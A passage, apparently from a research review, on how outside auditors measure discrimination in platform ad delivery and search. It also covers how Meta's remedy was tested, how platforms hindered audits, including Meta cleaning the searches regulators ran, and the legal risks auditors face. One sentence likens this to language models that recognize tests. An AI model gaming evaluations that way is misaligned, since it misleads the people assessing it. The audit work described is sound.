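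In the experiments, browsers with a female setting saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Because the setting was assigned at random, it must have caused the difference. But the advertiser might have targeted men, or other advertisers might have outbid it for women. A researcher who only receives ads can't see the targeting or the bids. Later auditors solved this problem by placing the ads themselves.

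### Same audience, different picture

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. In each experiment, the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and targeting, and differed only in their content. The ads therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers, and the same users were online to see them.

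The researchers also had to keep the budget fixed because it affects who sees an ad. When they ran one ad with daily limits from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach, and that advertisers with small budgets therefore lose more of the auctions to show them ads.

Facebook reported the gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and address. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so the location of the people who saw an ad indicated their race. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

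An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. The researchers then blanked out parts of each ad to see which part caused the difference. With only the web link left, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture restored most of the gap.

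One possible explanation was that men had clicked on the bodybuilding ad and Facebook had learned from their clicks. To test this, the researchers swapped the two pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender split had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine ones. The split was practically the same for the invisible versions as for the visible ones. Users could not have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

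Few people would object if Facebook showed cosmetics ads mostly to women. US law, however, prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit, so the researchers also ran ads for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures:

- Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white.
- Ads for janitors reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users.
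- Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female in the most extreme case.
- Ads for taxi drivers reached up to 75% Black users.

The audiences for housing ads differed little by gender, but the share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The evidence of steering is this gap between ads that ran side by side. The 27% figure alone does not show that Facebook steered luxury rentals away from white people, because a plain ad that linked to Google had a similar audience.

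The racial figures for jobs are less certain than those for housing. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, switching which regions supplied the white and Black voters, in case people in Charlotte and Wilmington liked different homes. They did not do this for the job ads, so regional differences in interest could explain part of the racial gaps. The gender figures came directly from Facebook, so they don't have this problem. Ali and colleagues also cautioned that their results describe only their own ads, and that other employers' lumber ads might reach different people.

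### Jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could still have argued that it was matching people to jobs they were qualified for. US employment law lets advertisers take necessary qualifications into account, and more men than women may have experience in logging. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) ruled out this explanation by comparing ads for two jobs with similar requirements at companies that employ different proportions of women.

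For example, delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart takes much the same skills, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are more often women. If a platform delivers ads for the two jobs based only on qualifications, they should reach similar shares of women. If it has learned who usually does each job, the Instacart ad should reach a larger share of women.

The researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per ad, and repeated each test on three audiences. The last three columns show how many of the three runs had a statistically significant gender gap.

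| Job | Companies compared | Women in the workforce | Facebook, optimized for applications | Facebook, optimized for reach | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 19% and 35% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 18% and 62% (industry figures) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

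On Facebook, the gaps were in the same direction as those in the real workforces. They were smaller when the researchers asked Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible ("reach") than when they asked it to show the ad to people likely to apply. An advertiser's choice of goal can therefore make the gap larger, but in most of the tests the researchers found a gap even with the more neutral goal.

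Only one of the nine LinkedIn tests gave a significant result. It was just over the threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about which ad reached more women. Nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this result is weak evidence. But the other eight don't prove that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral. LinkedIn gave no gender breakdown, so the researchers had to infer gender from location, which was missing for 31% to 44% of the views in one set of runs. In that set, women made up 49% of the known audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few views it could easily be chance.

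The paired design controls for qualifications, but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on a jeweller's job ad, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that a forecast of clicks is not a qualification, so it can't justify showing a job to fewer women. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether the relevant employment law applies to ad platforms.

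### The settlement with Meta

The legal case against Facebook began in March 2019, before either audit came out, when HUD, the housing department that had commissioned the paired tests of 1977, accused the company of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. Days later, Ali and colleagues published evidence that it did. Their experiments also directly contradicted an argument Facebook had made in another lawsuit, that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads".

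The Justice Department took over HUD's case and filed its complaint on June 21, 2022, having already reached a settlement with Facebook's parent company, Meta. According to the department's case summary, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also gave up a targeting tool for housing ads and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In the settlement, Meta did not admit any of the allegations.

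For each gender or racial group, VRS compares the group's share of a housing ad's views with its share of all ad views in the target audience over the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if men and women each account for 50% of the audience's usual ad views but 40% and 60% of the ad's views, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2 = 10%. VRS then raises or lowers the ad's bids for different users to reduce the variance. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

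Meta acknowledges that it created VRS as part of the settlement, but presents it as building on its own earlier work against discrimination. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), its head of civil rights points out that Meta already prevented advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. He also promises to extend VRS from housing ads to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even without such targeting. This is close to what the 2019 audit found, though Meta does not call it discrimination.

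The settlement set targets for the percentage of housing ads whose variance had to stay below 10% and below 5%. It also required an outside reviewer, whom Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the consulting firm's fifth report in that role, covers May to August 2024. Meta exceeded every target:

| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
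|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated the results and got exactly the same percentages as Meta. Because it worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its counts. Guidehouse had no records of individual users and created artificial data to test the rest of the process. The results on that data changed with the minimum probability required to assign someone a race. Guidehouse considered Meta's cutoff of 50% reasonable and in line with common practice.

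### Testing the remedy from outside

Meeting the targets doesn't mean that more people see housing ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement counts views, not people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. The race target for larger ads lets 19% of them exceed the 10% limit. Using public data on 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that if the ads over the limit were the most-viewed 19%, they would account for 79% of all views. The researchers did not find that Meta had exploited this loophole, but the published percentages are not enough to rule it out.

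To test VRS, the auditors bought the same ad twice, once with the label "housing", which switches VRS on, and once without. They used ads for things other than housing, such as hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta may reject a real housing ad without the label. They ran 36 pairs, half to study gender and half to study race. Each pair used two separate but similar audiences so that the two copies would not bid against each other.

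Without the label, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. However, the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with VRS, so those ads were bound to fall close to it. The test still shows that VRS gave very different ads audiences with a similar racial mix, which would be hard to explain if VRS did nothing.

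VRS made delivery more balanced, but for the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. The researchers then split a $20 budget equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than VRS did, so more balanced delivery did not require these losses.

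Meta had launched VRS for job and credit ads in October 2023, without court-ordered targets. It seemed to have much less effect on these ads than on housing ads. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without a label, 55% to 60% Black when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% Black when they labelled it as a housing ad. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences. If the difference holds more widely, Guidehouse's reports would not have shown it, because they covered only housing.

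*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on this audit, adds that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits. An ad's audience could be balanced by gender and by race and still include very few Black women.

### Who could keep measuring?

Outside auditors had shown that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed, but they could not easily have tracked the skew regularly. They saw results only for ads they had paid for, and the 2021 study cost almost $5,000 and took several months to prepare. Guidehouse could check housing ads across Meta's platforms every four months because a court settlement required Meta to supply the figures. But Guidehouse did not buy test ads or receive any cost data, so it could not have discovered that VRS made ads more expensive. Imana and colleagues recommend that official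 reviewers also run test ads.

A record that depends on a settlement also continues only until the settlement ends. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the most recent from October 2024 and revised that December. The U.S. government had told the court in a letter that the agreement and the court's oversight would end on June 27, 2026.

Meta still had special categories for housing, job and financial ads in September 2026, according to a copy of its help page saved by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. The page does not show whether choosing one of these categories still switches on VRS. An outsider could test this by repeating the paired ad purchases of 2025 and comparing the results with the data the researchers published.

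## How have platforms obstructed or distorted outside measurement?

Auditors could repeat the 2025 ad purchases only if Meta still sold ads and reported on them in much the same way. Outside measurement relies on pages, interfaces and prices that companies control and have often changed. Companies clearly made some of these changes to stop automated collection, but others may have harmed research only as a side effect. Outsiders seldom see the internal documents that would show whether the harm was intended.

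When an auditing tool starts to miss a third of what it used to record, it produces numbers that look like a change in the platform. Its owner would notice if the tool stopped working altogether, but may overlook this kind of partial failure.

### Page code that programs misread

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, recruited more than 16,000 people to install a browser extension called the Political Ad Collector. When a user scrolled past a political ad on Facebook, the extension saved the text and picture, opened the ad's menu and copied Facebook's explanation of why the user was seeing it. The extension collected more than 100,000 political ads.

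The extension found ads by looking for the word "Sponsored", which Facebook puts on every ad. In 2018 Facebook added invisible letters to the label. People still saw "Sponsored", but a program read "SpSonSsoSredS" and could miss the ad. Facebook later hid a "Sponsored" label in ordinary posts from friends, which could make a tool record those posts as ads.

In January 2019 Facebook began rejecting automated clicks on the button that opens the explanation of why a user was shown an ad. It could do this because browsers mark whether a click came from a mouse or from code. Programs could still like a page or click through on an ad. Ad-monitoring tools from Mozilla and the British group WhoTargetsMe stopped working the same month.

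Facebook did not deny that it was blocking such tools. Its spokesperson called the change a "routine update" against plug-ins that block or scrape ads, and said these plug-ins could expose people's information. A few months earlier, a Facebook executive had told ProPublica that its project served "an important purpose" but that the company would start enforcing its terms of service.

The blocking was deliberate, but the motive is less clear. ProPublica thought Facebook probably also intended some of the earlier changes to defeat ad blockers. That would explain the scrambled label better than the blocked clicks, since an ad blocker has no obvious reason to open an explanation of an ad. But Sam Jeffers, co-founder of WhoTargetsMe, claimed that Facebook was "deliberately obfuscating" its code and defeated changes to the plug-ins "within hours" (Engadget, 2019).

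The evidence of intent is weaker for a similar change in 2021. That September, The Markup noticed that Citizen Browser, its panel of Facebook users, was collecting less data. Its *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) traced the drop to junk text in ARIA tags, code that helps screen readers describe a page to blind users. New York University's Ad Observatory, which used these tags to identify ads, also lost much of its data until its team found a fix.

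Facebook said it had made no code changes "to block these research projects". Some ad blockers became less effective at around the same time, so Facebook may have disrupted the research tools unintentionally while targeting ad blockers. The junk characters also posed a risk to blind users, since a screen reader read them aloud as an unintelligible word in one of The Markup's tests.

The update had not yet reached every Facebook user, so a panel could have lost data from some members but not others. The loss could also have been uneven within a single feed. For example, if the new code hid half the ads in a feed of 20 ads and 80 other posts, the recording program would find 10 ads out of 90 posts in total, and the measured share of ads would fall from 20% to 11%.

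### Ten queries instead of one

For years, anyone could see 100 Google results on one page by adding "num=100" to a search's web address. Companies that track search rankings used this to collect the top 100 results with one request. PPC Land (2025) reports that Google removed this option without notice over the weekend of September 13 and 14, 2025. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Search rank and position tracking is a mess right now*, trackers then needed ten requests to get the same results, at ten times the cost.

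They responded in different ways:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| AccuRanker | Tracked the top 20 by default instead of the top 100 |
| Semrush | Kept its top ten results, but refreshed some rankings every two days instead of daily |
| SISTRIX | Recorded only the top ten at first, then restored 100 positions for the queries in its main index and for customers' own projects |
| seoClarity | Said that the change did not affect its users |

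SISTRIX also stopped updating its desktop results, which ended its desktop index. AccuRanker's volatility index had averaged movements across the top 100 search results, so 20 positions are not enough to calculate it.

Google gave no reason for the change. It said only that the parameter "is not something that we formally support", in a comment quoted by the marketing agency Brafton. Two marketers suggested explanations, though neither had evidence of Google's intentions. Johannes Beus, the founder of SISTRIX, thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, since Google faced political pressure and competition from ChatGPT. The other marketer, whose post Schwartz (2025) reproduced, blamed heavy scraping by AI companies.

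Google's own statistics changed at the same time. Search Console shows site owners how often their pages appeared in search results (impressions) and at what average position. Goodwin's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100* reports an analysis of 319 sites by Tyler Gargula of Locomotive Agency, in which impressions fell for 87.7% of the sites and 77.6% appeared for fewer distinct queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) reports a second analysis, in which impressions across 1,000 sites fell by about 25% in a week.

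The likely explanation is that Google had been counting the trackers as searchers. Whenever a tracker loaded 100 results, a site in 67th place would get an impression, although few people would have scrolled that far. Locomotive Agency's *Google Removes &num=100 Parameter* gives the example of a site that people see in 8th place and trackers find in 67th, with a reported average position of 57.2. That average implies five automated impressions for every one from a person.

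Gargula's data fit this account. Fewer queries now showed a site on the third page or beyond, and the largest losses were among short and medium-length queries, which trackers may check most often. But Search Engine Roundtable presented the explanation as speculation, and Google later disclosed another fault in the same figures.

Google acknowledges in *Data anomalies in Search Console* that a logging error made impression counts inaccurate from May 13, 2025 to April 27, 2026. The error also affected average position and click-through rate, but not clicks. Search Engine Land's *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts* explains that the impression counts were too high. Google employee John Mueller confirmed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (2026) that Google will not correct the old data.

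Any comparison of the weeks before and after September 14 therefore uses faulty data for both periods. A constant error would not cause a sudden fall, but outsiders can't tell whether the error was constant. SEOJuice's volatility index uses Search Console instead of scraping, which protects it from changes to Google's result pages but not from errors like this one.

### Blocking automated searches

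In January 2025, eight months before Google ended 100-result pages, many rank trackers lost access to fresh results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Causes Global SEO Tool Outages* reports that the outage affected trackers differently. SE Ranking recovered its ranking data before its data on other page features, while SISTRIX seemed unaffected. Semrush users reported stale data, but someone from the company said nothing unusual was happening.

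Google made no announcement at the time, but later stated in a lawsuit against the scraping company SerpApi that it had launched a system called SearchGuard that month. According to Search Engine Journal, SearchGuard sends a JavaScript challenge to requests from unrecognized sources, and the browser has to return specific information. IPWatchdog's *Google Sues SerpApi for ‘Parasitic’ Scraping and Circumvention of Protection Measures* (2025) reports that Google told the court the system had taken "tens of thousands of person hours and millions of dollars" to build.

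Google clearly intends to stop automated collection. Its rules prohibit automated queries and specifically mention rank checking. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, its spokesperson defended a new requirement that every searcher have JavaScript turned on as protection against bots, abuse and spam. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), emphasized the rights of websites and of those who license content to Google.

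None of these statements mentions researchers, and there is no sign that Google built SearchGuard to stop audits. But academics often rely on the same commercial services. Grossman and colleagues collected their main set of Google results through SerpApi in December 2025, the month Google sued the company. Google alleges that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of automated requests a day. An audit of 100 queries adds almost nothing to that traffic, but it would have to stop if SerpApi shut down.

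Auditors can count blocked requests, but they would have more trouble noticing if Google returned a normal-looking page with different results whenever it suspected a bot. This may be one reason Grossman and colleagues' automated collections matched each other less closely than their signed-in ones did, though their data can't show whether it is. Auditors could test for this by having a person and a program run the same search at the same moment from the same place, many times.

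### Did the platform change, or the instrument?

Differences between Google rankings recorded in early and late September 2025 could have several causes. Google was rolling out a spam update until September 22, so some rankings really were changing. It had also withdrawn the 100-result pages, and rank trackers were changing their own methods to cope.

For example, suppose a site is in the top 100 for 200 queries and in the top ten for 60 of them. If a tracker can suddenly record only the top ten results, it will show the site falling from 200 queries to 60, even though the site's rankings have not changed. SISTRIX's customers saw drops of this kind, with positions below tenth marked as lost. The remedy is to cut the older data to the top ten as well, which gives 60 queries both before and after. This makes the two periods comparable but discards most of the older record.

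Monitors therefore need to show that their own instrument has stayed the same before they report that a platform has changed. Ulloa and colleagues' log of version changes is one way to do this, and SISTRIX published status updates throughout the disruption. Monitors should also track the amount of data they receive, separately from its content. The Markup discovered Facebook's new code because it noticed a drop in volume.

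Facebook's new tags affected programs that nobody had edited, so an unchanged log doesn't show that a program still works. A monitor can check by testing the program on something with a known answer. For example, researchers who collect Facebook ads could ask a few volunteers each week to count the ads in their feeds by eye, then compare those counts with the program's. If the difference between the counts grows, the program is the more likely cause.

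Running the old and new versions of a measurement method side by side for a few weeks shows how much the switch itself alters the results. Google ended 100-result pages without notice in 2025, so trackers that depended on them could not make this comparison. They could have done so if they had already been collecting a small sample one page at a time.

### Access withdrawn

Researchers can usually use an API to collect data without reading page code, but the company can close it or raise the price. Twitter used to let approved academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. In February 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, it announced the end of free access. Musk's stated reason was that "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing it. By May, access to one million posts a month cost $5,000.

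Charging for access deters people who run large numbers of bots, but it also ends any research project that can't afford the fee, whether or not Twitter intended that. The cost is a particular problem for longitudinal monitoring because researchers must pay every month for as long as the record continues.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public Facebook and Instagram posts drew the most reactions, comments and shares. Meta argued that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data, including how often people had viewed a post. But only researchers at academic and other non-profit institutions could apply, so most commercial newsrooms lost access.

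The new tool contained data that CrowdTangle lacked. But anyone tracking Facebook over several years couldn't use view counts to continue a series based on reactions and shares. Researchers who had both tools before CrowdTangle closed could compare them on the same posts, while newsrooms that had only CrowdTangle could not.

### When the company's own data mislead

Researchers who cooperate with a platform avoid many of these obstacles, but they depend on the company to supply the right data. Facebook gave Social Science One, a project that arranged academic access to company data, a large dataset on the sharing of web links. In 2021 a professor noticed that the dataset's numbers did not match Facebook's recent report on its most widely viewed content. According to The Markup, the error potentially undermined years of academic studies.

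The dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leaning the company could not determine. Facebook called this a technical error and apologized. There is no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but an accidental one can do as much damage. People who rarely engage with politics probably share different links from those who do, and researchers could not correct for the missing half without knowing that it was missing. The professor could detect the problem only because Facebook had released a second set of figures.

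Users' own feeds can provide a similar check. When Facebook partly disabled ProPublica's extension in 2019, it offered its archive of political ads as an alternative. That January, ProPublica had used the extension to find that the archive was missing ads from four groups, which its volunteers had seen in their feeds. Facebook cancelled the ads and promised to investigate why it had not classified them as political. It was also testing an API for researchers, but this could search only by keyword, so researchers might miss a new kind of political ad until somebody thought of the right word.

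Data can also be accurate but come from an unusual period. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment that gave some randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the normal ranked feed. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that Facebook's ranking algorithm reduced misinformation.

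In a 2024 comment in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures during an experiment comparing its ranked feed with a chronological one. The measures, meant partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, reduced the amount of misinformation in the ranked feed. The experiment had therefore tested an unusually strict version of the algorithm, and readers might wrongly conclude that the everyday version limited misinformation just as well. The original researchers replied that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm might have produced different results.

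Random assignment made the comparison valid for those months, but it could not show how the algorithm behaved before or afterwards. Facebook said it aimed to protect the election, and Bagchi and colleagues' argument does not depend on Facebook having intended to influence the study. A continuous record starting before the election would have shown how unusual those months were.

### Cleaning up the searches that regulators make

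In the cases above, companies blocked tools, closed them or supplied poor data. Meta's handling of scam ads in Japan differs because the regulators' method kept working. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) is based on internal company documents, so it offers the best evidence of intent in any of these cases.

In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff realized that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. Then they ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 scam ads in the last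 week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that such ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification requirement.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this was misleading. He argued that Meta had removed the ads from its systems altogether, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect some users. But the documents also describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and the searches would have exaggerated the improvement. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches return none, although 9,500 are still running.

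Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Its staff compiled a "vast keyword list by country" meant to match what regulators might search for. They also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the ads Meta had already blocked. A monitor who ran the same default search before and after that change could have found fewer scam ads even if nothing else had changed.

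Another change made Meta's systems recheck ads whenever they appeared in a new library search. An auditor who searched for "guaranteed profit" every day would then have helped remove the ads they were trying to count. The results for that phrase could improve steadily while scams with other wording continued.

The problem was much larger than a few searches could reveal. Before Taiwan's government required verification, about 18% of Meta's advertising there broke at least one of the company's rules on false advertising or banned products, according to Meta's internal calculations. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Meta can still respond before a final decision.

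Longitudinal monitoring is especially vulnerable to this tactic because it depends on asking the same questions every time. A company that learns the questions can improve only those answers. Language models that recognize tests pose a related problem. Monitors can reduce the risk by adding fresh questions to each round, drawn at random from the same large pool as the fixed ones. If answers to the fixed questions improve much more than answers to the fresh ones, the company may have been targeting the fixed questions. Keeping the fixed questions unpublished protects them only partly, because the company receives every query. Meta's staff, for example, used the searches people had made in its own library to decide what to clean up.

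## What legal risks have auditors run?

Companies can also threaten auditors with legal action. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues worried mainly about US computer-crime law, which has since become less of a threat to researchers. Companies now rely more on their terms of service, and lately on a copyright law that Congress wrote to combat DVD and software piracy. Most of the rulings concern businesses that scrape data to sell it, so researchers usually have to work out how a ruling would apply to an audit.

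### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond authorized access. Companies can also sue under it, but they must show, among other things, losses of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The Act plainly covers breaking into an account with a stolen password, but auditors needed to know whether it also covers breaking a website's rules, for instance by opening an account under a false name, as most sock puppet audits of social media require.

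In 2016 Sandvig and three other researchers, together with the publisher First Look Media, sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of the Northeastern team, wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers. The researchers argued that the CFAA would violate their freedom of speech if it made this a crime. The American Civil Liberties Union represented them. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written for a later case, quotes a 2018 ruling in which the judge compared scraping to "using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes". In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, he decided that the planned study would not be a crime under the CFAA merely because it broke the sites' terms. That left no free-speech question to settle, so he dismissed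 the case. The decision gave the researchers the answer they wanted, but it does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because his job gave him access to the database. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, whatever a person's reasons for going through it. It did not decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. That question matters for sock puppets because a platform's software lets the false accounts in while its terms forbid them.

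The company hiQ Labs scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that LinkedIn probably could not use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to stop the scraping, because anyone could view the profiles without logging in. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, which used Facebook members' accounts with their permission but carried on after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet address. An auditor who scrapes public pages is therefore safer than one who keeps using Facebook accounts after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

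*Amazon v. Perplexity* also involved accounts behind a login. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the Assistant from the site. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or a similar California law.

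The appeals judges reasoned that to "access" a computer under the CFAA means to enter it, and that only a person can do so. As Cooley explains, the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers, so the customer accessed them. Power Ventures' own systems, by contrast, had sent messages directly through Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI agent, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

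The ruling probably helps panels, because a browser extension like the GESIS one runs on the participant's computer, in the participant's account and with their consent, much like the Assistant. The ruling is less helpful to people who run scripted accounts. When Morosini and colleagues had a language model operate accounts on X, the researchers were the users, so a court would still have to decide whether X had authorized them.

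The decision is also narrow. The judges assessed only Amazon's chances of winning, and noted that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy. FindLaw reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider. Everything-PR, a public relations site, reported that the court refused on September 10 and that the case was returning to the trial court.

Prosecution has become less likely as well. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to bring CFAA charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. But the department could withdraw that policy, and companies can still sue.

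### Terms of service

hiQ's success under the CFAA did not save it. LinkedIn showed that hiQ had broken its user agreement, which banned scraping and fake accounts, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Breach of contract is not a crime, but the contract can forbid things that the criminal law allows. A company can also enforce its terms without a court, by closing accounts.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University's Ad Observatory ran a browser extension through which volunteers sent them the political ads they saw on Facebook. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that they stop. They refused, and in August 2021 the company disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad archive and to CrowdTangle. The extension still worked in the volunteers' browsers, but the researchers could no longer compare the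 ads it collected with Facebook's data.

Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of people whose information the extension collected without their consent. It also cited its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself published. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to the company that the settlement allowed for good-faith research in the public interest.

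AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ended its study of Instagram in July 2021, before Facebook, the app's owner, had taken any formal step against it. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded what Instagram showed them, and an early analysis suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people wearing little clothing. In May, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the app's terms and also European privacy law, since the feeds contained posts by people who had not consented. The company mentioned moving to a "more formal engagement". AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and said that it could not risk a lawsuit against such a large company. Facebook denied making any threat.

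The privacy argument is stronger against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU, because an Instagram feed includes private people's posts as well as ads. The concern also had some basis in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app gathered data for a political consultancy on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the app. But AlgorithmWatch said that it deleted other users' data as soon as it reached its server, and The Markup's panel had similar safeguards. A blanket ban on automated collection treats such projects the same as careless ones. Facebook was also deciding which research into its own conduct to allow.

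X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports on hate speech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X claimed that the scraping broke its terms and cost it millions of dollars when advertisers left in response to the findings. By this logic, an audit that persuaded more advertisers to leave would expose the auditor to larger damages.

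A federal judge dismissed the case on March 25, 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, the law professor Rub gives two reasons for the contract ruling. When the parties agreed to the terms in 2019, nobody could have foreseen that a breach would cause losses of this kind. The judge also regarded the claim as a defamation case in disguise, which the First Amendment did not allow.

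X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. In early December the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed briefs supporting CCDH, still listed the case as awaiting a decision.

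The appeals court's reasoning will matter as much as its ruling. If the court relies only on what X and CCDH could have foreseen, platforms can warn users about such losses in new terms, as Rub points out. A ruling based on the free-speech reason would be harder to avoid. X's terms from November 2024 already set damages for heavy scraping, at $15,000 for every million posts that someone views beyond a limit of one million a day. Most audits, including that of Morosini and colleagues, are far too small to reach that limit.

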